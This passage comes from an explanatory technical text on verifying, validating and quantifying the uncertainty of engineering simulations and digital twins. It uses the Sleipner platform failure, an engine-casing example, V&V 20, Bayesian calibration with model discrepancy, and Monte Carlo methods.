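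There was no public inquiry because nobody died (Wackers, *Resonating Cultures*, 2004). The figures come from investigations by the companies involved and from later engineering studies. *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that the designers divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, the blocks that make up the grid in this kind of analysis. Where the wall failed, the calculated shear forces, which tend to slice through a wall, were 53% of the correct values, an underestimate of 47%. Wackers gives 43%, and *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from the international engineering simulation association NAFEMS, gives 45%.

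Wackers traces the underestimate to choices about the grid. The designers filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls, and in the computer model this left four elements along a wall instead of six. Some elements were also skewed, by 13 and 26 degrees. According to the handbook for NASTRAN, the commercial program they used, results were generally good up to 45 degrees. An outside verifier raised concerns about irregular elements, and the designers corrected some but left those in the tricells. In these accounts, the error came from the model the designers built and not from a bug in NASTRAN, so code verification alone would not have saved the platform. The designers lacked a good estimate of the error in this particular force.

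NAFEMS later analysed a simplified tricell and found that the calculated shear force depended strongly on how an engineer extracted it from the results. Adding up the forces at the grid points gave the exact value even on the coarsest grid. Adding up the stresses across the wall gave a force with the wrong sign on one side of the critical section when the grid was coarse, and a spread of about 20% remained on the finest grid. In a related test on a single wall, one error in the bending moment was larger with four elements along each edge than with two, so comparing two coarse grids would have been misleading. The shear force could be worked out by hand, because by symmetry each end of the wall carries half the load.

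The numerical error was not the only cause. Statoil, the company that operated the gas field, found that the steel reinforcement was also badly detailed, and that the joint would have needed a separate analysis even if the forces had been right. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, add that the design formula overstated the wall's strength. It predicted failure under 120 metres of water, whereas their analysis predicted 62 metres. The wall had to withstand 105 metres, the planned 70 metres multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. The designers could not make the walls much thicker, because the structure had to float. They trusted their calculations enough to specify outer walls of 490 millimetres instead of 500.

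The base had cost about $180 million, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million. Engineers designed the replacement by hand with pre-computer methods, because finding and fixing the flaws in the software routines would have taken too long. Most of the new base had been built before the new computer results were ready.

Wackers disputes the usual verdict that the designers made a fundamental error, because they broke no fixed rule and their work passed every formal check. This is a fair objection to blaming them with hindsight, but the calculated force was still wrong. If anything, their compliance shows the weakness of relying on general rules about the shape of elements, such as a limit of 45 degrees, which don't measure the error in the force that the wall has to resist.

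### What a digital twin adds

Roy notes that code verification can usually be done once for a given set of program options, but solution verification is necessary for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones. A twin's inputs change constantly, and there is rarely time for a full grid study. Halving the cell size in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight, so the finest casing grid has 64 times as many cells as the coarsest. A practical compromise is to study the grids in advance for the most demanding conditions, such as a take-off on a very hot day, and attach the largest error found to every forecast within the range studied. If a fast surrogate model replaces the grid calculation, its own error adds to the grid error.

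Twins also combine programs from different suppliers. One program might calculate the gas temperature in an engine and another the metal temperature. If the metal program always uses the gas temperature from the previous step, the combination can be only first-order accurate, even though each program is second-order accurate alone. The faulty cooling program had much the same error, but here the error is in the connection between the programs, so neither supplier's tests would find it. A manufactured solution for the combined system could reveal it. Waters (2025) warns in *Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) of Digital Twins* that mixing physics-based models with machine learning makes it even harder to isolate the source of an error.

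Software updates can invalidate earlier checks. The published SU2 results, for example, apply to version 7.0.0, so later versions need to be tested again. Routine recalibration leaves the code unchanged, so the code tests still stand. However, a new conductivity value estimated from sensor data may alter the temperature pattern enough to require a new grid study.

A twin also needs code that keeps it synchronised with its physical counterpart, and checking the order of accuracy does not test this code. Sensor readings can arrive late or in the wrong order. If a twin treats a reading from ten seconds ago as current, it can misrepresent the counterpart's present state even when it solves every equation correctly.

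### Proving that a twin follows its rules

Huang, Varshney and Willcox (2024), in *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control*, addressed synchronisation for a small drone with wireless sensors on its wings. The twin estimates the drone's structural health and sends back commands for gentler or sharper turns. They described the system in TLA, the Temporal Logic of Actions, a mathematical language for stating what a system may do at each step. A program called a model checker then worked through every state the described system could reach and tested 25 properties.

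One property required each command the drone carries out to be newer than the one before. The model checker found a sequence that broke this rule. In that sequence, the drone carries out a backup command with time stamp 1 because nothing else has arrived. A command from the twin then arrives, also with time stamp 1, and the drone obeys it although it is out of date. The researchers had forgotten to have the drone check the time stamp of an incoming command, and they corrected the description. Ordinary testing might have missed the fault because it appears only when messages arrive in a particular order.

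The check covered about 12.6 million distinct states and took 15 hours, for a drone with two sensors and at most three manoeuvres. Adding a third sensor raised the time to two days, which is a serious obstacle for an aircraft engine with about 100. The result also depends on several simplifications:

- The checker examined a description of the twin and not the software that would run on it. Huang and colleagues leave closing that gap to future work.
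- They assumed that the correct message always arrives eventually, which excludes a permanent loss of radio contact.
- The main property requires the drone and the twin to be synchronised "eventually", with no deadline. A twin that caught up after a dangerous turn would satisfy it.
- They treated the model that predicts structural health as a black box and, in ordinary conditions, let its estimate vary by only about two standard deviations. If the errors are normal, about one estimate in 20 falls outside that range.

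*A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins* (Khedr, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a simulated greenhouse in which each plant pot has its own twin. The twins use shared data on temperature, humidity and light to recommend when to water. The researchers wrote formal rules for the separate parts, for example that soil moisture must stay between 0 and 100%. A software tool then listed the statements that must be proved to show that the rules hold. The tool could check the main functions, but it left nearly half of the 49 statements for the central pot model unchecked because they involved values that the model reads from outside while it runs.

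Khedr and colleagues did not verify the greenhouse as a whole, and they explain why proofs about its parts would not be enough. Each pot's twin might predict moisture within its own error limit, but if the pots share a limited water supply, their interactions could amplify the errors. Twins that are safe individually might also issue conflicting commands.

Even a complete proof would cover only what follows from the stated rules. For example, a model that reported 50% moisture for every pot, wet or dry, would satisfy the rule that moisture must stay between 0 and 100%. Khedr and colleagues include a separate rule that the predicted moisture must stay within a set distance of the real moisture, and they list calibration and comparison with measurements as the evidence for it.

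## Does the model match the real system, and under which conditions?

The grid study estimated the numerical error in the casing forecast at about 0.5 °C, but this covers only the error in solving the model's equations. If the equations leave out a leak of hot gas, the forecast could be wrong by far more. Engineers can check for such errors only by comparing the model with measurements, and agreement under one set of conditions does not guarantee agreement under another.

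### Planning a validation experiment

Engineers run a validation experiment to learn how accurately a model predicts, so they have to measure more than in a routine engine test, which usually checks whether the engine works. A routine test may record only that the casing stayed below 600 °C. To test a model, engineers also need the gas temperature, the flow of cooling air and the conductivity of the alloy, because the model cannot reproduce the test without them.

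Planning begins with the quantity of interest, here the casing's peak temperature, and the accuracy that the decision requires. If the operator can accept a model that underestimates the peak by up to 25 °C, the acceptance criterion might be that engineers are about 95% confident that the underestimate is no larger. In its handbook on models and simulations, NASA (2026) advises projects to set such criteria before the comparison starts. Otherwise, people who have already seen the result and are short of money or time may be tempted to call it good enough. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), each project defines its criteria and a designated technical authority approves them.

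Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, recommend that modellers and experimenters design the test together. The modellers first run the program to find where the casing should be hottest, which shows where to put the thermometers. After the test, the experimenters share the measured inputs but withhold the casing temperatures until the modellers commit to a prediction. Without this blind comparison, a modeller who knows that the measured temperature is 532 °C may keep revising doubtful assumptions until the program gives a similar result.

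The inputs must describe the test as it happened. Suppose the plan called for gas at 900 °C but the rig reached only 880 °C, and the casing warms by 0.4 °C for each extra degree of gas temperature. A modeller who uses the planned figure will predict a casing 8 °C too hot, and the error will look like a fault in the model. International benchmark tests for nuclear reactor accidents began in 1977. *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) notes that their organisers saw the need to report the conditions that the test facility achieved instead of those requested, with careful estimates of the measurement uncertainty.

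Engineers often plot predictions and measurements on the same graph and judge the match by eye. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, consider this inadequate, especially for complex systems whose safety depends on simulation. On an axis from 0 to 1,000 °C, two curves that differ by 25 °C can look almost identical.

### Why calibration data cannot test the model

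Suppose the program predicts 520 °C for a test in which the casing reached 532 °C. An engineer could raise the model's heat-transfer coefficient, which sets how readily heat passes from the gas to the metal, until the program also gives 532 °C. This match is no evidence that the model is right, because many wrong models could be adjusted to match the same measurement. If the 12 °C difference came from a leak of hot gas that occurs only at high thrust, the adjusted model will overestimate the temperature at low thrust.

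Roache (2008) insists in *Validation* that "calibration is not validation", and that validation begins only when engineers compare the calibrated model with data they did not use to adjust it. He accepts that a model with few adjustable parameters is fairly convincing if it matches many measurements at once, but says that matching new data would be more convincing. NASA's handbook recommends keeping back part of the data for this comparison. It adds that machine-learning surrogates can fit the tuning data very well but do poorly on other inputs.

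Engineers can use held-back data as an independent test only once. In groundwater modelling, some practitioners calibrate a model on half their data and test it on the other half. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) reports that the model typically does badly on this test and the modellers then adjust it again. The second half has then been used for calibration too, so no independent data remains to test the final version.

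Oberkampf and Trucano saw similar behaviour among analysts of complex industrial flows, who often responded to a failed comparison by recalibrating the model, changing its assumptions or blaming the experimenters. They accept recalibration as a practical way to make predictions for conditions very close to those the existing data cover, but warn that it rarely corrects the model's underlying weakness. A digital twin is especially prone to this problem because it recalibrates itself throughout its life. One remedy is to compare each forecast with the new sensor readings before the twin uses them to update itself.

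### From single parts to the whole system

When a model fails a test against a whole engine, the result doesn't identify which part of the model is wrong. A flawed model can also pass if errors in its different parts cancel, as they did in the short basketball drops.

To reduce both problems, engineers build up a hierarchy of experiments, each more complicated than the last. Oberkampf and Trucano illustrate the approach with a hypersonic cruise missile, whose physical processes they separate and simplify before considering how they interact. For the casing, a hierarchy might look like this:

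| Experiment | What it tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Heated sample of the alloy | conductivity | no gas flow and no real geometry |
| Flat plate between hot gas and cooling air | heat transfer at the surface | simple shape |
| Complete casing in a test rig | temperature pattern in the metal | artificial gas supply |
| Casing in a running engine | everything together | few sensors, many uncertain inputs |

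At the lower levels, engineers can measure nearly every input and study one process at a time. NASA's handbook notes that they can then "lock down" the properties they have established, which leaves less to adjust when they test the complete system. If a full-engine model matched the test data only after someone changed the measured conductivity, the match would look suspicious.

Testing a model's components separately cannot replace testing the whole model. As an engine warms up, its casing expands, which may widen a gap and let more hot gas reach the metal. Separate models of the gas flow and the metal could each pass every test and still miss this effect.

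The complete casing in the rig is also unlikely to be the one the twin represents. The handbook calls the source of the comparison data the "referent" and asks reviewers to list how it differs from the real system. A new casing on a rig might have a smoother surface and tighter seals than one that has flown for ten years, so good agreement between the model and the rig data is only partial evidence that the model matches the older casing.

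### Calculating the model's error

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard method, V&V 20, for models of fluid flow and heat transfer. It grew out of a US Navy research programme in the late 1990s, which asked whether designers of the next generation of ships could rely on flow simulations. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, explains the method, which starts from the comparison error:

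E = S − D

Here S is the simulation's result and D is the measured value. E is not the same as the model's error, because S and D contain other errors as well. If δ stands for an error of unknown size,

E = δ_model + (δ_input + δ_num − δ_D)

The term δ_model is the error from the model's equations and assumptions, δ_input comes from the inputs, δ_num from the numerical solution, and δ_D from the measurement. Nobody knows the three errors in the brackets, but engineers can estimate a standard uncertainty u for each. If the errors are independent, these combine into the validation uncertainty:

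u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model's error then probably lies close to E, within a range set by u_val.

In the casing test, S is 520 °C and D is 532 °C. The numerical uncertainty is 0.5 °C, from a grid study, and the measurement uncertainty is 3 °C. The input uncertainty has to be worked out from how strongly each input affects the result. Suppose the gas temperature has a standard uncertainty of 8 °C. At 0.4 °C of casing temperature per degree of gas, it contributes 3.2 °C. If the remaining uncertainty in the alloy's conductivity contributes another 2.4 °C, the total is √(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4 °C. Then

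E = 520 − 532 = −12 °C

u_val = √(0.5² + 4² + 3²) ≈ 5 °C

For about 95% confidence, engineers usually take two standard uncertainties on either side of the estimate, assuming the combined errors are roughly normal. The model's error is then −12 ± 10 °C, so the model underestimates the peak temperature by roughly 2 to 22 °C. Zero lies outside this range, so the other errors are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The largest underestimate in this range, 22 °C, is within the 25 °C that the operator can accept.

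The simple formula does not apply if the simulation and the measurement share a source of error. For example, a laboratory might calibrate the gas thermometer and the casing thermometer against the same faulty standard. Both would be wrong in the same direction, and the errors would partly cancel in E. V&V 20 has a longer formula for such cases.

Adding 12 °C to every forecast would be a calibration, so the corrected model would need a test against new data. One comparison does not show whether the error stays at 12 °C under other conditions. If the forecast for the flight in the earlier example were also 12 °C too low, the expected peak would be 572 °C instead of 560 °C, and the margin would shrink from 40 to 28 °C.

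Romero (2020), in *Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space*, warns against counting some uncertainties twice. Some uncertainties, such as that of the rig's gas thermometer, belong only to the test. Others, which Romero calls "traveling" uncertainties, affect every later use of the model, such as an uncertain constant inside it. V&V 20 includes both kinds in the validation uncertainty. If a forecast already allows for the uncertain constant, an engineer who adds the full validation uncertainty will count that constant's uncertainty twice.

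### Noisy data can make a model look better

Some analysts would declare the model valid if E is no larger than the uncertainty of the comparison, here 2 × u_val. The casing model fails this test, because 12 °C is more than 10 °C. Now suppose the engineers had used a cheaper thermometer with a standard uncertainty of 6 °C, which happened to give the same reading:

u_val = √(0.5² + 4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2 °C

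Twice this is about 14.5 °C, so the model passes. Neither the model nor the casing has changed, but the engineers know less than before. The model could now be underestimating the temperature by up to 26.5 °C or overestimating it by up to 2.5 °C, so there is less reason to rely on it.

Checking whether the error bars of the prediction and the measurement overlap has the same flaw, because wider bars overlap more easily. NASA's handbook allows this check for a quick look but describes statistical tests, such as the t-test, as more reliable. However, a t-test used only to find a significant difference can also be easier to pass with poor data, because noise makes a real difference harder to detect.

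The operator's criterion avoids this problem because it applies to the whole range of possible error, so noisier data make it harder to meet, as they should in a safety decision. The model is acceptable with the better thermometer, where the largest plausible underestimate is 22 °C, but not with the cheaper one, where it is 26.5 °C.

V&V 20 contains no such criterion. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that its procedure estimates the model's error and is not a pass/fail exercise. Roache argues that acceptance belongs to a separate step, because an error of 5% may be tolerable in one project and not in another. He considers it extreme to insist that validation include a tolerance set in advance. NASA's handbook, by contrast, includes criteria set in advance as part of validation. The two positions are easy to combine. The engineers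 can report −12 ± 10 °C, and each project team can compare that result with a limit it wrote down beforehand. Setting the limit early matters whether or not it counts as part of validation.

### Comparing a spread of outcomes

A single comparison is not enough if the real temperature varies from one run to the next. Suppose engineers run another casing test four times, and small, uncontrolled changes in airflow produce peaks of 500, 513, 527 and 540 °C. The modellers also vary the airflow in their program, which, to keep the example simple, gives four equally likely results of 515, 518, 522 and 525 °C. Both sets average 520 °C, so comparing the averages shows no error. But the real casing reached 540 °C, 15 °C more than the model's highest result.

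The area metric, which Roy and Oberkampf describe, compares the full distributions:

d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

F(x) is the proportion of simulated results at or below the temperature x, and Sₙ(x) is the same proportion for the n measurements. Plotted against temperature, each rises from 0 to 1, and d is the area between the two curves. With equal numbers of results on both sides, the area is simply the average gap after sorting. The lowest results differ by 15 °C, the next two pairs by 5 °C each, and the highest by 15 °C, so

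d = (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) ÷ 4 = 10 °C

The answer is in degrees, like the quantity of interest, and it is zero only if the distributions match exactly.

Romero points out that different faults can produce the same area. A model that gave 490, 503, 517 and 530 °C would also have an area of 10 °C. Its spread would be right but every result would be 10 °C too low, so adding 10 °C to each would correct it. Adding 10 °C to the original model's results would make their average wrong and still leave the highest 5 °C too low. Romero prefers to compare percentiles directly, such as the temperature that only 5% of runs exceed, because safety margins depend on them.

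Small samples limit both approaches. If the true peaks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 °C, even a perfect model will score about 6 °C on average against four measurements, because four values cannot form a smooth curve. In an example from Romero, an engineer fits a normal distribution to eight measurements and calculates the range that should contain the middle 95% of outcomes. That range covers the true middle 95% only about 26% of the time, and even with 32 measurements it does so only 28% of the time.

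The choice between the methods depends on the kind of uncertainty. V&V 20 mainly estimates how far the model is from the true value of one quantity in one test, while the area metric measures how well the model reproduces the variation between tests. Romero shows why confusing the two kinds of uncertainty causes trouble, using two bell curves that coincide exactly, one for the simulation and one for the experiment. If the curves represent real variation from run to run, the model reproduces that variation perfectly. If they represent ignorance about a single fixed temperature, the model's error could still be large, because the true value and the prediction could lie at opposite ends of the curves.

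### The domain of validation

A result of −12 ± 10 °C applies to one quantity under one set of conditions. *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* (Hills, 2010) limits the standard's scope to results of this kind, which NASA's handbook calls "point validation". Engineers therefore repeat the comparison at other thrusts, air temperatures and altitudes. The region of conditions in which the model has compared favourably with measurements is its domain of validation.

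NASA's handbook gives an example from the International Space Station, whose structure casts shadows on its solar arrays and reduces their power. A model of this effect used a simplified shape for the station and made little allowance for light reflected from nearby equipment. Engineers compared its results with video images and electrical readings from orbit, and the predicted current matched the readings well. NASA considers this strong evidence for the model because the measurements came from the real station in operation, covered its whole operating range and agreed with the model for every quantity of interest.

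Few models have such complete coverage, so engineers rely on the model between the tested points. NAFEMS's *Validation domain* explains that this assumes the error at an untested point is similar to the error at its neighbours. The assumption is reasonable if the physics changes gradually, but risky if smooth airflow becomes turbulent between two tests, because a model that is accurate for one kind of flow may be poor for the other.

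Listing the range of each input separately can also make the domain look larger than it is. Suppose engineers tested the casing at high thrust only on cold days and at low thrust only on hot days. The listed ranges would include high thrust on a hot day, when the casing is most likely to overheat, even though nobody tested that combination.

The list of conditions may omit some that matter. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) illustrates this by extending the falling-ball example to include air resistance. Analysts estimate two numbers in the model, gravity and a drag constant, from timed drops of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 metres, then want to predict the fall of a softball. A cautious analyst would trust the model only for the three tested balls. A more liberal one would trust it for any ball whose size and density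 lie between theirs, including a softball. But a softball may also differ in surface smoothness, which affects drag and which size and density do not describe. The council notes that nobody has found a rigorous mathematical way to measure how close a new case is to the tested ones.

The volume of foam entered into the Crater model was clearly outside the range it had been tested on. Users of a digital twin may not be able to spot such a mismatch as easily, so the software should compare current conditions with the tested combinations and warn users when there is no close match.

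A model's validity also depends on its intended use. In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) identify three conditions in a widely quoted definition of validation: a domain, a range of accuracy and a purpose. If the domain or the purpose changes, engineers need to validate the model again. For example, when a decision relies on a 40 °C safety margin, an underestimate of up to 22 °C could use up more than half of it.

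Roache disagrees that validation must be tied to an intended use. He points out that modellers in 2008 could learn from measurements of turbulent flow published in 1985, although the experimenters had no such use in mind, and that nobody needs to repeat a good comparison for each new use. He is right that the measured error remains a fact about the model, but the use still determines whether that error is small enough and whether the test measured the relevant quantity.

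A twin in service collects new data that can extend its domain, but only to conditions that the system meets in normal operation. Mertens and Denil assume that operators cannot interrupt a working system to run experiments on it. An engine twin may therefore gather thousands of comparisons from cruising flight and none from an engine fire or a blocked cooling duct. The twin's forecasts for those emergencies remain unvalidated unless engineers test them separately on a rig.

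### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that no one can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They were writing about the groundwater and rock models that US agencies were using to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. They take "verified" to mean "shown to be true" and object to official definitions under which a validated model reflects how the real world behaves.

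Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because it states everything that affects its conclusion. The ground beneath a waste store is open because modellers know its properties only at a few drill holes, have to average over what lies between them, and cannot rule out outside influences such as a change in climate. Even the measurements depend on assumptions about the instruments.

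Agreement with data cannot prove that a model is true, because a false model might match the same data. Inferring truth from the match is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. Several different models can fit the same measurements, and errors within one model can cancel unnoticed. Oreskes and colleagues describe models that need readjusting whenever new data arrive as having only "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared earlier predictions with later events, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

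They conclude that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never prove it true. They would replace "validated" with neutral descriptions of how well a model performs, and they want modellers to show how closely a model matches reality and where it stops matching.

Engineers reply that validation, as they define it, does not mean showing that a model is true. The National Academies' definition for digital twins concerns the "degree" to which a model is accurate for its intended uses. V&V 20 produces an estimate of a model's error and the uncertainty in that estimate, and a model known to be false can have a small error. For example, the falling-ball model without air resistance is false for every ball, yet it is accurate enough for a bowling ball dropped from a tower. The philosopher Michael Weisberg similarly notes in *Validating Idealized Models* that scientists build many models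 that they never intended as truthful representations.

This reply answers the logical objection and gives Oreskes and colleagues much of what they asked for. They wanted the degree of correspondence and its limits, and an error of −12 ± 10 °C with a documented domain gives both. Roache endorses the warning that talk of validation is meaningless without significant further qualifications. So part of the disagreement is about wording, but the wording matters because a manager or a member of the public who hears that a model "is validated" may well think the model is right. Engineers can prevent this by always stating the quantity, the conditions and the size of the error.

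The practical objection is harder to answer, because a measured error describes past tests and no calculation can guarantee that the next case will resemble them. How serious this is depends on the system. Nobody can run a waste store for 10,000 years to check a forecast, but engineers can heat a casing repeatedly, measure its inputs and test its parts separately to expose errors that cancel each other out. Even so, an engine in service may meet conditions that the rig tests did not cover, such as volcanic ash or the wrong seal fitted by a mechanic.

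## How is the uncertainty of a prediction estimated?

In the rig test, the casing model underestimated the peak temperature by 12 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 5 °C. Engineers need two kinds of calculation to work out what this means for the 560 °C flight forecast. Inverse uncertainty quantification uses measurements to estimate the model's parameters and errors. Forward propagation carries the remaining uncertainty through the model to the quantity of interest. In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, the statistician O'Hagan (2016) complained that applied mathematicians had built tools for forward propagation without studying how uncertain the inputs are or how wrong the model's structure may be. Poor estimates of either lead to a poor result, even if the propagation is perfect.

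### Where the uncertainty comes from

| Source | Example in the casing forecast |
|---|---|
| Inputs | gas temperature and cooling airflow on the next flight |
| Parameters | conductivity of the alloy |
| Model discrepancy | a leak of hot gas that the equations leave out |
| Numerical error | grid cells that are too large |
| Sensors | a drifting thermometer in the engine |
| Human choices | which tests to rely on, or how to extract a peak from the results |

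Model discrepancy is the difference between reality and the model that remains even with the best parameter values. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers, Lord and colleagues, 2021) traces it to simplified or missing physics, numerical approximations and assumptions that do not hold, so it can overlap with numerical error. In a twin, errors also pass from one component to the next. A drifting sensor can distort the estimate of the engine's health, which distorts the gas temperature supplied to the casing model. Chen and colleagues note that developers usually build and evaluate these components in isolation.

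The same mismatch can have several explanations. Errors in the model's equations could explain all 12 °C. Alternatively, the rig's gas may have been 8 °C hotter than its thermometer showed, which would explain 3.2 °C. An error of one standard uncertainty in the conductivity could explain another 2.4 °C, and the casing thermometer might have read 3 °C too high. The equations would then be responsible for only 3.4 °C. None of these three errors is unusually large, but all of them would have to act in the same direction.

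The flight forecast depends on which explanation is correct. An error in the rig's thermometers affects only the rig's measurements, so the forecast needs no correction. If the model's conductivity is wrong, the forecast needs correcting for every flight. If a leak opens only at high thrust, the forecast needs correcting only for flights that reach high thrust.

### Learning a parameter from measurements

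Bayesian calibration combines what engineers believed about a parameter before a test with what the test showed:

p(θ | z) ∝ p(z | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is the parameter and z the measurements. The prior, p(θ), describes the belief about θ before the test. The likelihood, p(z | θ), is the probability of obtaining these measurements if θ were the true value. Their product, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is the posterior, which describes the belief after the test.

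For the casing, let θ be the percentage by which the heat-transfer coefficient differs from its handbook value. The engineers' prior for θ is centred on zero with a standard uncertainty of 10%, and each extra 1% raises the predicted peak by 1 °C. If they attribute the whole mismatch to the coefficient, the test gives an estimate of 12%, with a standard uncertainty of 5%. With normal distributions, each estimate's weight is one over its squared uncertainty, so the test counts four times as much as the prior. The posterior is centred on (4 × 12 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 9.6%, with a standard uncertainty of about 4.5%.

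The calculation is rarely this short for real models. Instead, a computer tries thousands of parameter values and keeps them in proportion to their posterior probability, often using a fast surrogate in place of the full model.

Ten such tests with independent errors, all showing the same 12 °C shortfall, would give an estimate of 11.7% with a standard uncertainty of 1.6%. This estimate is sound if the equations are right for some value of the coefficient. But if a leak is causing the shortfall, the estimate is wrong, and each additional test makes the engineers more confident in it.

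### Allowing for a wrong model

In 2001, Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a model of the data that includes the discrepancy explicitly:

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Measurement i, taken under conditions xᵢ, equals the simulator's output η at the best parameter values, plus the discrepancy δ under those conditions, plus a measurement error ε. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) gives the usual assumptions that the measurement errors are normally distributed and that the prior for δ is a Gaussian process with a mean of zero. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Analysts who use this prior typically expect δ to be near zero and to change smoothly, so a test at one thrust helps them estimate δ at similar thrusts but helps little at distant ones.

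Engineers can use δ to correct a twin. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* describes learning δ from one set of data and adding it to the simulator's output, so that the sum reflects what the physical system does.

Leaving δ out has a cost, which Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied in 2014 with a deliberately simple machine. A user puts in effort x and gets out work y. The simulator is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency at low effort, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x ÷ (1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β that result from ignoring the discrepancy, with their standard deviations:

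| Number of observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data make the estimates more precise but not more accurate. In the middle column, the true value lies 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than 6 with 91. The estimate also depends on where the observations were made, even though a machine has only one efficiency at low effort.

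The calibrated simulator's predictions are also inaccurate. At an effort of 6, beyond the data in the middle column, it gives 0.571 × 6 = 3.43, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, but the real machine produces 3.0.

Another of O'Hagan's examples is more like the casing. An object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools, and its temperature peaks at 12.17. A simulator with a slightly wrong cooling law predicts a peak of 19.42 ± 1.55 when calibrated on 91 readings from the early part of the heating. With readings that extend past the peak, it predicts 11.85 ± 0.08. That is much closer but still four standard deviations too low, and underestimating the peak is the more dangerous error when there is a temperature limit.

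### What the discrepancy term repairs

Modelling δ with a Gaussian process gives the simple machine's efficiency a much wider posterior, which no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate but still misses the true value of 0.65. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, quote average estimates from the 2014 study of 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. These are further from 0.65 than the estimates that ignored discrepancy, although the wider posteriors better reflect the uncertainty.

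This happens because the data constrain only the sum of the simulator and the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the real machine produces 1.18. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 gives this output, and so does an efficiency of 0.55 with a discrepancy of +0.08. For any efficiency β, some discrepancy curve δ fits the data perfectly, so even unlimited data cannot separate the two. Statisticians call such a parameter non-identifiable.

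Prior knowledge can help separate a model's discrepancy from its parameters. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero and have zero slope at zero effort, and to fall as effort rises, because friction can only reduce the work done. With these constraints, the average estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638. Li and Xiong object that such precise conditions on a discrepancy are hard to obtain in practice. Their own method requires only the average discrepancy over some range of conditions.

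They tried it on a ball falling through air, using a simulator that ignored air resistance. The true gravitational acceleration was 10 m/s². When they assumed an average discrepancy of zero over the whole one-second fall, they estimated about 7.6 m/s². When they assumed it only for the first half-second, when the ball is slow and drag is small, they got 8.7 to 8.9. With the correct average, they got 9.8 to 9.9, but they could calculate that average only because they already knew the true answer. The method always returns a single value, and its accuracy depends on the assumption about the discrepancy.

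More varied data also help. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends calibrating against several outputs or operating conditions at once. A wrong heat-transfer coefficient should affect the casing at every thrust, but the suspected leak would appear only at high thrust, so tests at low and high thrust would help tell them apart.

How much this matters depends on what the twin is for. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. O'Hagan agrees as long as the prediction stays within the range of the data, where the estimated discrepancy makes up for a wrong parameter. A planner can therefore tolerate a wrong coefficient when predicting only the casing's peak temperature under tested conditions,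 but not when assessing how worn a turbine is, because an engine twin's health values are themselves estimated parameters. An unmodelled leak could be mistaken for wear.

Outside the range of the data, even the correct parameter value is not enough for an accurate prediction. With the true efficiency of 0.65, the simple machine's simulator predicts 3.9 at an effort of 6, which is less accurate than the 3.43 it predicts with the wrong efficiency. Correcting the prediction requires the discrepancy between the simulator and the machine at that effort, which has not been observed.

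### Carrying the uncertainty through the model

Once engineers have distributions for the uncertain quantities, the simplest way to propagate them is Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw a random value for every uncertain input, parameter and discrepancy from its distribution.
2. Run the model with those values and record the peak temperature.
3. Repeat N times.
4. Use the recorded temperatures as a sample of the possible outcomes. The fraction above 600 °C estimates the failure probability p.

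The method works for any model, however complicated, and its accuracy does not depend directly on the number of inputs. Its weakness is rare events. The relative error of the estimate, meaning its standard deviation divided by p, is

√((1 − p) ÷ (N × p)) ≈ 1 ÷ √(N × p)

N × p is the expected number of failures in the sample, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If p is 1%, that takes about 10,000 runs. If p is one in a million, it takes about 100 million runs, which would occupy a single computer for 190 years at one minute per run. At that failure probability, 10,000 runs would have a 99% chance of producing no failures, and the estimated risk would then be zero.

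Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing more of them from the dangerous region. The analyst replaces the real input distribution π with another distribution q, under which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight of π ÷ q to compensate:

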